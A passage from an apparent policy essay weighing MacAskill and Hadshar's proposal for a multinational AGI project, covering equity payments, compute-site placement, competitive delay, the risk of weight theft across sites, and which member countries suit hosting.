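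Equity has a similar weakness, because the profits might arrive when the leading country no longer needs anyone else's money. It is also only partly a side payment, since members have to buy it, though a discount would make it one. MacAskill suggests, for instance, that Taiwan might get equity at a reduced rate in return for chip factories. He also reserves 10 per cent of the equity for countries that follow the rules, which is entirely a side payment because they get it without investing. Half of that is divided equally among them, so each of 190 countries would get less than 0.03 per cent of the project.

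A compute site creates far fewer jobs per billion dollars than an aircraft factory, so it does badly on the test for choosing between work and cash. Sites could still be a good choice if they cost the project almost nothing extra, or if the host valued physical control.

### Could the delay cost the project its lead?

If China or a company outside the agreement is only six months behind, the project can't wait three years for grid connections in eight countries. MacAskill warns that an international project could fall behind competitors because it would be more bureaucratic than an American one. The EU's repeated postponements of its AI gigafactories suggest that he is right to worry.

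Training need not be much slower if the sites are well connected. The project could also start in existing data centres and add new ones as they open, but partners would then have paid before they had a site at home to use as leverage. They could withhold part of each payment until their own site was running, or start with public computers in their own countries, as the EFAI countries plan to do.

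MacAskill would instead make the project's lead big enough to survive some delay. The project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would attempt alone, and members would ban rival runs on their territory. That might work, but only if governments agree early. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and admits that raising so much for a single project could be politically difficult. The plan also does little about a rival in a country that refuses to join.

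### Can many governments keep a secret?

One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading in a multilateral project, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable. In reply, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting membership, holding contractors to strict security rules and giving members only encrypted pieces of the weights. Intelsat shared all its technical information, but an AGI project wouldn't have to. MacAskill and Hadshar add that some spread of the technology might be good, because it would keep power from becoming too concentrated.

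These measures help by letting a country be a member without hosting a site. A member that only votes and uses the model through the internet adds a few officials who know secrets, while one with a working copy of the weights adds another place to steal them from. A thief needs to succeed at only one site, so the risk grows with the number of sites. Suppose each site with a copy has a 2 per cent chance per year of a serious theft, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent with one site and 60 per cent with nine. These numbers are invented, and better security would reduce them.

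The alternative may not be very secure either. MacAskill counts the international project's greater government involvement as a possible security advantage over private companies, but its extra participants as a disadvantage compared with a project run by the American government alone. So the objection to involving nine governments is strong if the alternative is one government, but much weaker if it is several competing companies.

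### Which members should have a site?

Sites make most sense in countries that the project would choose anyway for their cheap power and fast grid connections. Placing a site there adds almost no cost, and the host contributes something scarce. The host should own its share of the chips and have the right to run other models on them if the project breaks up. The sites can deter the leading country only if they make up a large part of the project's computing and the hosts agree in advance to respond together if one of them is expelled.

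Among the proposed founders, Canada and Britain fit this description best if they can supply the electricity. Both are trusted allies, but neither controls as important a part of the chip supply as the Netherlands does, so a site would add to their bargaining power. The Netherlands can already threaten to withhold ASML's machines, a stronger threat than any data centre would give it. South Korea, Japan and Germany also have some leverage of this kind. All four countries might reasonably prefer more votes and guaranteed access over a compute site.

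A site is a poor offer to a small country with an overstretched grid. New Zealand would get about 200 permanent jobs and a very large electricity customer, but acting alone, the country could delay a training run by only a week. It would do better to ask for cheap access to the model and insist that the treaty include the founders' veto. If the other members barely trust a government, they would be reckless to give it a site with the newest weights, and it would probably not be won over by a site without them.
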